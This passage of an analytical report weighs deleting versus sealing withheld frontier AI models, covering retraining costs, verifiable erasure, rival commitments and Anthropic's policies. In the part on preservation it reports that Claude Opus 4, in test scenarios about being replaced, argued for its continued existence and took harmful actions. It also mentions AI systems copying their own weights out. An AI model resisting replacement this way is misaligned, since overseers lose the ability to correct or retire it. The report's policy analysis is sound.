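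Protecting the model from theft and preventing the developer from rebuilding it require different deletions. Most thieves don't have a training cluster, so the priority against theft is to delete anything that contains weights, followed by distilled models and large collections of outputs. Code and environments are of little use to a criminal group, though a state with its own AI industry could use them. Preventing the developer from rebuilding the model is much harder because it has the cluster and the staff. It would also have to give up the base model and environments, which are often the foundation of products it still sells. If it keeps them, it only has to repeat the last stage of training, which for R1 took 5% of the computing.

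Deleting everything would destroy evidence about why the model was dangerous. Early checkpoints can show when a bad tendency appeared, and a faulty grader may have caused it. Researchers would need the logs to understand an incident, and a company whose systems the model had broken into might need them in court.

The law may also forbid some of the deletion. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the general requirement lasted until September. Any copy of the weights held by a government laboratory might count as a federal record, which officials may destroy only under set procedures. Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly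 advise consulting the people responsible for records before erasing anything.

A reasonable compromise is to destroy the weights, checkpoints, variants, distilled models and bulk logs, after a court or regulator has released any that are under a preservation order. The developer would keep the test results, the incident reports and a few hundred selected transcripts, encrypted under a split key. Even a small archive carries some risk, since 1,000 examples were enough to improve a capable model. It therefore shouldn't include complete demonstrations of the skill that led the developer to withhold the model. The archive would let researchers check what happened, but they could never run a new test on the model.

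## What it costs to train a deleted model again

A developer that deletes a model can train another of equal capability for much less than it spent developing the first. Most of the computing a developer pays for before a release goes into experiments, synthetic data and models that never reach customers, rather than the *final training run*, which produces the released weights.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on final runs. They worked out the cost of most runs from the number of arithmetic operations involved:

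$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
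| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

Deleting the weights destroys only the product of the final run. The developer still knows which experiments worked and, if it kept the code and settings, doesn't have to repeat them. On these figures, OpenAI could have repeated all its final runs of 2024 for about a tenth of what it spent on research and development computing.

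A rival would have to do some of the research itself, but less than OpenAI did, because it can copy what already works. A company that follows others should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its computing budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model that may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, so the evidence is weak.

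### Estimates for frontier models

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps the best-known public database of training runs. In July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. That run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. No developer of a closed frontier model from 2026 appears to have published a figure, Epoch AI doesn't seem to have estimated one, and only informal guesses exist.

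Extrapolating from older models is risky because individual models can depart a long way from the trend, which Epoch AI puts at about fivefold annual growth since 2020 in the computing used to train frontier language models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI broke its own pattern with GPT-5 in 2025. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken 10²⁷ operations for pre-training alone, and GPT-4.5, a very large model released that February, had been widely seen as disappointing.

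Estimates in dollars are a little more recent. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs of 45 frontier models by adding up wear on the chips, networking and energy, and found that it was growing 2.4-fold a year. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) uses Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date. By July 2026, that cost had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

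For GPT-6 Astra, there is a press estimate. OpenAI called it the company's largest run and said it had used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, assuming 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. The low end is

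$$100{,}000 \times 24 \times 90 \times \$2.50 = \$540 \text{ million}.$$

Infobae gives no source for the length of the run. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 100 days, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice the total for training Grok 4.

These totals combine pre-training with reinforcement learning, and an operation costs more in the second stage. Reinforcement learning requires the model to write out many attempts at each task, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of that capacity. For reinforcement learning they give 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. If pre-training uses 25% and reinforcement learning uses 10%, each reinforcement learning operation costs 2.5 times as much.

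This affects how much a developer saves by keeping the base model. If the equal split that xAI showed for Grok 4 meant equal operations, reinforcement learning took

$$\frac{2.5}{1 + 2.5} \approx 71\%$$

of the money, and the base model would save only 29% of the cost of retraining. (If the chart compared chip-hours, the saving would be half.) Keeping the base model of DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, would save about 95%. Nobody outside the companies seems to know the split for a 2026 frontier model.

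### The cost of delay

A large developer could easily afford to repeat a $750 million run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for the year, according to Epoch AI. But the developer would have to take scarce chips away from other work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic told investors customer demand consistently exceeds its available computing power.

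In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar spent on serving. At that average, moving $750 million of computing from customers to retraining would give up about $5 billion in revenue. That estimate is probably too high, because a sensible company would drop its least profitable work first. Anthropic could also take the chips from research, which received most of its computing, but that would delay the next model.

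Retraining also takes months. If Infobae's figures are right, repeating the Astra run would take three or four months. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier models have grown by about 40% a year since 2020 and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

A withheld model earns little while a pause lasts, so the developer starts to lose revenue only when the pause ends. A developer that sealed its model could then have it back within days or weeks, while one that deleted it would wait for the new run and the tests that follow. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at over $40 billion, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Suppose the missing model would have added 10% to that. A four-month wait would cost

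$$\$40 \text{ billion} \times 0.10 \times \tfrac{4}{12} \approx \$1.3 \text{ billion},$$

which is more than the top estimate for the Astra run itself. The developer could avoid some of this by starting the run before the pause ended, if the rules allowed it. It would then have dangerous weights to guard again.

Competitors catch up while a developer is without its deleted model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If a developer deletes a model at the start of a three-month pause and then takes four months to rebuild it, anyone may be able to download a model that is about as good at hacking by the time the rebuild is finished. The rebuilt model would then be worth less to the developer, and the deletion would have protected the public for only about seven months.

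The loss is greater if the deleted model was helping to build its successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's stock-market filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own AI development. A developer that believes this would expect deletion to slow the development of every later model, and no estimate of training costs includes that delay.

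### How fast the price falls

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing. They improve the model's design, the training method and the selection of data. If the computing needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run that costs *C*₀ today will cost

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{t}}$$

after *t* years. Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. At 3, a $500 million run costs $500 million ÷ 9, or about $56 million, after two years.

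| Time since deletion | Cost at 3 times a year | Cost at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $380 million | $180 million |
| 1 year | $167 million | $8.3 million |
| 2 years | $56 million | $139,000 |
| 5 years | $2.1 million | 64 cents |

The last figure is absurd, which is a good reason not to project the fastest estimates far ahead. The estimates vary so widely partly because they measure different things. The figure of about 3 comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted ordinary text. It found that the computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months.

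Aaron Scher's much higher estimate, from 2025, concerns catch-up, or how quickly later models match a level already reached by a frontier model. Distillation from stronger models makes catching up easier. Replacing a deleted model is closer to catch-up, as long as stronger models are still available to learn from.

Cheaper chips lower the cost further, but the savings are small over a pause of a few weeks. If the cost falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by only about 17% in two months.

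### GPT-2 and GPT-4

GPT-2 is the best-documented example of a withheld model becoming cheap to reproduce. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the 1.5-billion-weight model but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Others didn't have the weights or OpenAI's collection of web pages, but they had a published description of the method.

That June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model of the same size. It was weaker than OpenAI's, and he decided not to release it. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a version that performed about as well as the original on several tests. They had collected their own web pages and used about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI published the full model in November.

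| When | Who | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2019 | OpenAI | $43,000 |
| August 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen | $50,000 |
| July 2024 | Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | $670 |
| January 2026 | Karpathy, with a project called nanochat | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | $40 to $48 |

According to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) reproduces, OpenAI used 32 chips for 168 hours in 2019, at about $8 per chip-hour, and the nanochat run in January 2026 used eight newer chips for 3.04 hours, at about $3 per chip-hour. Karpathy calculates that the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. For March, the software vendor Apidog reports a run of 1.65 hours costing $48, although it would cost about $40 at January's hourly price.

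Cheaper chip-hours account for a factor of only about 2.7 in the January figure. Faster chips and better methods together account for the remaining factor of roughly 220, so Karpathy's rate does not isolate the effect of better methods.

The price also fell unevenly. It didn't fall in the first six months. Between 2019 and 2024 it fell by a factor of about 2.2 a year, and over the next year and a half by a factor of about 4 a year. Part of the reason may be that people started competing. nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* ranks the fastest runs, and the record fell from 3.04 hours to 2.76 in the leaderboard's first week.

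Retraining a model can also take fewer people than training it the first time. In an April 2025 video about training GPT-4.5, Sam Altman asked his colleagues how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5, guessed five to ten people, while OpenAI had credited hundreds with the original GPT-4. Daniel Selsam added that it's much easier to do something once you know somebody else has done it. Paino's guess was informal, and it assumed a team inside OpenAI with the company's current code and computers.

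### When a pause stops the fall

GPT-2 became cheap to train during seven years in which AI research was unrestricted and chip makers sold ever faster products. A pause may end both conditions. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months, and his scheme also includes tracking chip production and moving chips into monitored data centres.

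Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the 10²⁴ operations that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow. If research continued and the computing needed fell threefold a year, somebody could train an equivalent model within the limit after about 5.7 years, or after about 18 months if it fell 60-fold a year. The treaty would therefore have to restrict research as well, or keep lowering its limit.

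If the restrictions worked, training a deleted model again would stay expensive. For example, if they cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, the $500 million run would cost about $347 million after two years instead of $56 million. The run would also be illegal until the pause ended.

Restrictions on research may not work very well. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let inspectors into secret programmes. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, which makes them easier to track. But if AI systems can do the research, rules aimed at people will have much less effect.

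In the voluntary pauses of 2026, by contrast, one company at a time stopped some of its work for weeks while everyone else carried on, so the cost of retraining presumably kept falling.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A strict pause could even make retraining more expensive, because people forget skills they no longer practise. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented" this way. Weapons designers told them in interviews that they relied on judgement acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that can't be fully written down. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the craft even if it had the old drawings.

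MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument has some historical support. The Soviet Union took until 1949 to test an atomic bomb, even though it had Klaus Fuchs's description of the American plutonium bomb, and Britain took until 1952, even though it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Both also had to produce the plutonium, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that reinvention would be easier than the original work, since everyone would know it was possible.

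Fogbank, the warhead material that cost the US government an extra $69 million to make again, is an even closer parallel to retraining. Los Alamos later explained that engineers had followed the old process in a new plant, but the product wasn't right because modern cleaning methods had removed an impurity in one of the ingredients that the original material depended on. The people who made it in the 1980s hadn't known the impurity was necessary, so even perfect records of what they thought they were doing would have left it out.

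A training run could depend on something equally obscure, such as a faulty data filter that happened to remove harmful text. But much more of the process is in code, which a developer can store and run again exactly. Code also becomes harder to run as the chips and libraries it was written for disappear, but engineers can usually read it, and AI models can now help them.

The more serious danger is that the team breaks up. Paino's five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 because they had kept training models since. After a five-year pause on research, the same people might be in other jobs, and nobody would have recently debugged a run on 100,000 chips. A developer could preserve some of these skills by continuing to train small, permitted models, as nuclear laboratories do with simulations and experiments short of a full test. But small runs don't teach people to handle the failures that appear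 only at full scale.

### A different model comes back

Even successful retraining gives the developer a model of similar ability but almost certainly different weights. Training starts from random numbers and takes its data in a random order. The developer can repeat both by saving the *seed*, the number from which the computer generates all its random choices, but that isn't enough to reproduce the original weights.

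The remaining differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. When thousands of chips add numbers together, the order can depend on how the software divides the work and which chip finishes first. Each training step builds on the one before, so a difference in the last digit can grow until the two runs have quite different weights.

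Engineers can remove this source of variation with enough care. Google reported in 2022 that it could restart training of its PaLM model from any checkpoint and get bit-for-bit identical results. But about 20 times during training, PaLM's performance suddenly worsened, and engineers manually went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped a few hundred batches of data. Anyone repeating the run would need a record of every intervention, the same software and, in practice, the same kind of chips. Reinforcement learning on live tools is even harder to repeat, because a website may respond differently the second time.

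If the developer published a digest of the weights before deleting them, anyone with the retrained weights could check whether they matched the deleted ones exactly.

A retrained model's different weights can make it behave differently from the deleted model, even if both get the same test scores. In 2019, Thomas McCoy and two colleagues fine-tuned a language model, BERT, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used the same data each time and changed only the random choices. On ordinary test questions, the 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66%. BERT is tiny by current standards, and frontier models may be more consistent. But a developer can't assume that a retrained model will behave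 like the old one in unusual situations, which matter most for safety.

The retrained model may not have a bad tendency that the first picked up from an unlucky training run. But if the tendency came from a faulty grader that the developer hasn't found, the second model will probably have it too. Researchers can't compare the two models once the original has been deleted.

The data may have changed as well. Licences expire, and courts can order companies to delete files. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and to destroy its copies of pirated books. A 2024 study by the Data Provenance Initiative found that more than a quarter of the most important sources in C4, a popular collection of web text, had barred AI companies' automated collectors within about a year. A developer that saved the old pages still has the text, but its lawyers may object to training on it again.

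Some of the training signal comes from other models. According to Axios, OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had trained with other models playing a significant role in supervision. A developer that has since retired or deleted the supervising models would have to retrain the model with different ones, which might reward different behaviour.

The new model therefore needs its own safety tests. Filters that check prompts and answers may still work, since they read only text, but the developer has to confirm this. Probes will not carry over, because a model trained from scratch arranges its internal numbers differently, so researchers have to train new ones. Apollo's six-person assessment at OpenAI was to last four months, and repeating an assessment on that scale could double the delay caused by the training run. The evaluators could run the new model on prompts saved from the old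 one and compare its answers with the old model's. Similar answers would be mildly reassuring, but a few hundred saved transcripts can't cover the situations where the two models are most likely to differ.

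## Deletion as a commitment that others can believe

A developer that deletes a model gives up something that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but the loss might be worthwhile if it persuades a rival to hold back too. In a 1956 essay on bargaining, the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can gain by giving up an option.

One of Schelling's examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. His word alone won't convince the seller, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets his price. The bet only works if the seller knows about it and the buyer can't cancel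 it.

### A pause between two rivals

Suppose two rival companies or states, A and B, each have a withheld model. Each can hold its model back or run it. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| | B holds | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A runs | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both do better if they both hold than if they both run. But each gets one point more by running, whatever the other does. Without an enforceable agreement, both run and get 1 point each.

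Suppose A deletes its model and B can see that it has. B gets 3 by holding and 4 by running, so B runs. A ends up with 0, which is worse than if it had done nothing. If both delete, each gets 3, minus whatever the model was worth to it for other purposes. If neither can check on the other, each does better by keeping a hidden copy, and each expects the other to do the same. If either can rebuild its model in a month, the agreement lasts about a month. In this game, deletion helps only if the rival can observe it, it is hard to undo, and the rival also deletes its model.

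The last of these conditions depends on what the rival wants. If running alone is worth only 2, because the owner fears the model too, B would rather hold as long as A holds, and would run only for fear that A was about to. If A visibly deletes its model, B loses that fear and holds, even though it still has its own model. Nobody knows which game the frontier developers are playing, and they may disagree about it themselves.

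Deletion can also protect a developer from pressure. A robber has little reason to threaten a cashier who can't open the safe. Similarly, investors who want a model released, or a general who wants to use it, have less to gain by pressuring a company that no longer has the weights.

### Why observation is difficult

*The Closing Window* argues that a state could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, for three main reasons. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and in many checkpoints. The developer may take a copy out of supposedly secure hardware, more easily than an outside thief could. And somebody may have made a copy before the monitoring began. Barnett therefore says that creating a catastrophically dangerous model is "almost impossible" to reverse, and thinks it would be far easier not to train one.

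The second reason has the weakest evidence, while the other two are hard to dispute. Barnett cites a 2022 study of *side channels*, physical traces such as electromagnetic emissions that reveal what a chip is calculating. That study worked on a microcontroller running a small network, and reading a trillion weights out of data-centre chips this way would be far harder. But a developer employs the people who run the machines, so it has easier methods than side channels.

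Rivals may not need proof, however. Suppose A and B have both agreed to delete, and let *d* be the chance that inspectors find a hidden copy before its owner can use it. A cheat who is caught faces sanctions and ends up with 1. On average, cheating then gives

$$4(1-d) + 1 \times d = 4 - 3d.$$

An honest party gets 3, so a party does worse by cheating if *d* is above one third. If running the model alone is worth 20 instead of 4, cheating gives 20 − 19*d*, and inspectors need an 89% chance of finding the copy to deter it. A model that could automate AI research might be worth that much to its owner. The sanctions would also have to be strong, because a party that has really deleted its model can't run it in response to another party's cheating.

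### Partial answers

In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik devised a *proof of secure erasure* for small devices such as sensors. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, followed by a key. The device has to return a digest of the key and all the data. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can only answer correctly if it has overwritten everything else. Because the key arrives last, the device can't calculate the digest as the data comes in and discard the data as it goes.

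The method would also work on a server in principle. Filling 32 terabytes at 10 gigabytes a second takes less than an hour. A server that kept a one-terabyte model could reproduce a terabyte of the random data only by chance. But the inspector has to know how much storage the machine really has. Solid-state drives contain spare flash that the computer can't address, and 7% of a 30-terabyte drive is about 2 terabytes, enough to hide the model. The machine also has to be cut off from every other machine during the test, or it could send the model away and fetch it back later. Even a perfect result covers only the machines tested, and a copy may still be on a tape in somebody's house.

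Logs could help inspectors work out which copies of a model should exist. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips record digests of the weights in their memory at intervals, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. With a complete log, inspectors could also ask what happened to each checkpoint. Logging has to start when the training run does, so it can't help much with the models that developers withheld in 2026.

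Inspectors can also talk to people. If 20 employees know about a hidden copy and each has a 3% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46,$$

or 46%. With only three people in the secret, it falls to about 9%. There is some precedent for intrusive inspection, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted it at nuclear sites under the START treaties, as Barnett points out. Those inspectors were counting missiles, though, which are much harder to hide than a portable drive.

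Quantum physics makes it possible to prove deletion, but for a different problem. In 2020, Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam published a way to encrypt a message in particles such as photons so that the holder can later prove it has destroyed the encrypted message. The sender encodes the message in photons polarised horizontally or vertically and mixes in check photons polarised diagonally, without revealing which are which. To delete the message, the holder measures every photon diagonally and reports the results. This scrambles the message but gives the right answers for the check photons. A holder who tries to keep the message by measuring every photon horizontally and vertically has to guess the answers for the check photons, with about a one in a million chance of getting 20 right.

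This works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. But weights are ordinary numbers, and a developer that has trained a model has already had them in a form that can be copied. The method might eventually let an outside custodian prove that it has given up a key share, which is small enough to need only a modest number of photons. Even that is a long way off, because today's quantum memories keep their contents for hours at best.

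Inspectors who monitor the chips don't need to find the file, because weights are useless until somebody runs them. Barnett describes two approaches: detecting forbidden kinds of work, and checking that chips run only approved models. As a last resort, states could switch their AI chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but this would also stop all the useful work those chips do. Monitoring is easier because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But if there were 10 million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99.9% of them, the other 10,000 would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, each with room for a one-terabyte model.

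Even so, chip monitoring makes a hidden copy less valuable. Under the assumptions used earlier for a trillion-weight model, eight chips can produce at most about 1,600 tokens a second, enough to run about 30 copies at 50 tokens a second each. That might be plenty for finding flaws in a rival's software, but it is very little for automating AI research, where a developer could run many thousands of copies without monitoring. If running the model in secret is worth less than 3, the developer is better off not cheating, even when nobody can detect it.

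These methods work better together. If the 20 employees give a 46% chance of exposure and chip monitoring independently adds a 30% chance of catching the copy in use, the combined chance of detection is about 62%. That is enough to deter cheating when running alone is worth 4, but not when it is worth 20. Barnett is writing for governments that want high assurance against a catastrophe, and "unsolved" is a fair description for them. Two companies trying to keep a six-month agreement could manage with much less assurance.

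### Breakout time

Even if A can prove that it has deleted its model, B has to consider how quickly A could train another. In nuclear diplomacy, *breakout time* is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to break an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep this at a year or more, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. For a deleted model, breakout time is how long the developer would need to rebuild a model of equal ability. Deletion makes an agreement safer only if

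$$T_{\text{breakout}} > T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{response}}.$$

Suppose inspectors need two months to notice a forbidden training run, and governments need another six to agree on what to do. Rebuilding a deleted model would then have to take at least eight months for governments to act in time. Repeating a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take roughly 100 days on 100,000 chips, plus some time for preparation and testing, so the model would be back several months before governments acted.

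Limits on training can close that gap. The time for a run is

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times r},$$

where *C* is the number of operations required, *N* the number of chips and *r* the useful speed of each chip. If an agreement limits every developer to 10,000 chips, the same run takes 1,000 days. But *C* falls as methods improve. At the threefold yearly rate, a run started one year later would take 333 days, and at the 60-fold rate, the highest estimate that Barnett cites, about 17. A chip limit therefore weakens with time, just as a limit on operations does.

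Deletion causes less delay if the developer keeps the base model. If later training took only 5% of the computing, as with DeepSeek's R1, repeating the training would take 5 days instead of 100. Other people's models also limit the delay, because any developer can start from the best model available for download. Whatever models remain in use will help with the rebuilding too, so it may take less time than the original work did.

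If a developer can unlock a sealed model on its own, it could be using the model again within a few days. Deletion therefore looks like the stronger commitment, but only if something else prevents retraining. Without limits on training, the developer could retrain the model in a few months, at considerable expense.

### Anthropic's rules on deletion

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has published a rule for deleting weights. Its rivals' safety frameworks cover safeguards and halting development but don't seem to require deletion. In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) planned for the possibility that a model would prove more dangerous during training than the company's security could handle. Staff would immediately lock down access to the weights. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then decide whether the danger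 justified deleting them.

By version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), that decision had become a rule. Section 6.2 applies when a model needs the company's ASL-3 safeguards and they aren't ready. The security part of ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing weights. Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. If these weren't adequate, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". It expected to do this rarely, and it doesn't seem to have deleted a model under the rule.

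Under the same section, until the security standard was in place, Anthropic would not train another model of comparable or greater ability and would pause any training run that reached that level. Deletion would therefore have been hard to undo, because the company couldn't immediately start making the model again.

The policy did less well on the other two conditions. The plan for interim measures would go to Anthropic's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that advises on the policy, and an outside firm would review compliance with the main procedures about once a year. But the policy gave rivals and governments no way to check that a particular model had been deleted. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The promise therefore depended partly on what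 rivals did, which is sensible in the first game above, where being the only one to delete gives the worst result.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.1, from April, has no rule on deleting weights, and the changelog in version 3.4, from July, lists nothing that would restore one. The new policy promises to delay development in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The other is when all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic (2026) adds that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

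Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In effect, Anthropic is saying that its rivals are in the first game. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

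The argument is reasonable, but the change also weakened Anthropic's future promises. Unlike the buyer in Schelling's example, who can't cancel his bet, Anthropic's board could change the scaling policy, and did so nine months after version 2.2 took effect. In the critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but still thinks the change broke promises people had relied on and made later coordination harder, including between developers and governments. A rival asked to delete its own model in exchange for a promise from Anthropic would have good reason to ask for more than a company policy.

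Outsiders also judge a promise by how much the promiser gives up. Anthropic's share price jumped when it paused general releases on 30 November, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but a rival who thought investors had rewarded the pause might doubt that it was much of a sacrifice. Deleting a finished model would be more convincing evidence of commitment, provided outsiders could verify the deletion.

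### A promise to keep the weights

In November 2025, while version 2.2 was still in force, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in "significant internal use" from then on, and makes no exception for models that turn out to be dangerous. For about sixteen weeks, this promise therefore conflicted with version 2.2, which could require Anthropic to delete a released model.

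The commitment doesn't cover a model that Anthropic has trained but neither released nor used much internally. Anthropic doesn't define "significant" internal use, so it's unclear whether some withheld models are covered. The commitment may not have covered the model whose full internal deployment Anthropic delayed in the autumn of 2026, because Anthropic was limiting its use at that point. It probably doesn't cover checkpoints or experimental variants either.

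Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping old models:

- Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence and preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when it had no other options.
- Some users value particular models.
- Researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones.
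- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative of the four.

Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. These interviews are weak evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything, because training shapes the answers.

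The reasons apply unevenly to a withheld model. Few or no users would miss it. The research reason is stronger than usual, as explained earlier. The first reason is harder to apply, because a model stored on tape can't resist anything. A promise of preservation could only influence the model before storage, during training and testing, or later models that learn from their training text how developers treated earlier ones.

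In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom argues that if society has to adopt a rule to avoid provoking an AI system, the developer should never have built and deployed that system. His main criticism of Anthropic's promise to keep model weights is that a model may turn out to be too dangerous to keep. He imagines that a future Claude has been in use for some time when people discover that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. Keeping the weights could then be "unacceptably reckless", since somebody might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. He thinks this scenario is plausible enough that Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise.

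### The welfare objection to deletion

The moral objection to deletion is that it can't be undone. If a model's weights fit on a $100 tape and there is even a small chance that the model has interests, destroying the weights for convenience seems careless. Häggström doesn't try to settle whether AI systems can be sentient, but he thinks some precaution is justified.

The strength of this objection to deleting a withheld model depends on what could be harmed. If a model can have experiences only while it is running, deleting a stored one causes no suffering. Deletion would then matter only because the model could never run again. A permanently sealed model would never run again either, so the objection is strongest when the developer expects to unlock the model one day. Retraining wouldn't answer the objection, because the new model would have different weights and might not count as the same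 individual.

The objection also has to be weighed against the harm a stolen model might do to people. A model's speculative interest in running again is a poor reason to accept a substantial risk of a pandemic, but a better reason to spend a little more on storage when the remaining risk of theft is very small.

### Sealing as an alternative to deletion

Reversible sealing does much to satisfy both sides, because it preserves the weights, as the preservation commitment requires, and leaves thieves far fewer ways to reach them. A reader commenting on haggstrom's essay suggested something similar, which was to keep the dangerous model in an offline, high-security facility where researchers can study it for a time, and to set a date for permanent deletion.

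Sealing can also work as a commitment between rivals if the developer gives up the power to unlock the model alone. Suppose A encrypts its model under a key that is the sum of two numbers, keeps one number and gives the other to B. A can't open the encrypted copy without B's consent. If A breaks the agreement, it has to retrain the model or use a hidden copy, as it would after deletion. Unlike deletion, sealing also lets B make the encrypted copy permanently unreadable by destroying its own number, so B doesn't have to trust A's account of an erasure.

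Under this arrangement, B can cheat on its side of the agreement and then refuse to let A respond. Neutral key holders could instead hold the second number under a 2-of-3 scheme, with instructions to release it if they find that B has cheated. B would then have to trust the key holders.

None of this deals with copies outside the package, so sealing needs the same inspections and chip monitoring as deletion. Sealed weights can also be stolen, or seized by a government. A developer that fears its own government more than its rivals may therefore still prefer deletion, because officials can compel people to hand over a key but not weights that no longer exist.

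The reader's deletion date could reduce that risk over time. The holders could agree to destroy their shares on a fixed date unless enough of them vote to renew the seal, which would make deletion the default. Rivals would find this easier to believe than a deletion by the developer alone, because if three honest holders of a 3-of-5 key destroy their shares, the other two can't unlock the model.

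## What smallpox and other destroy-or-keep decisions show

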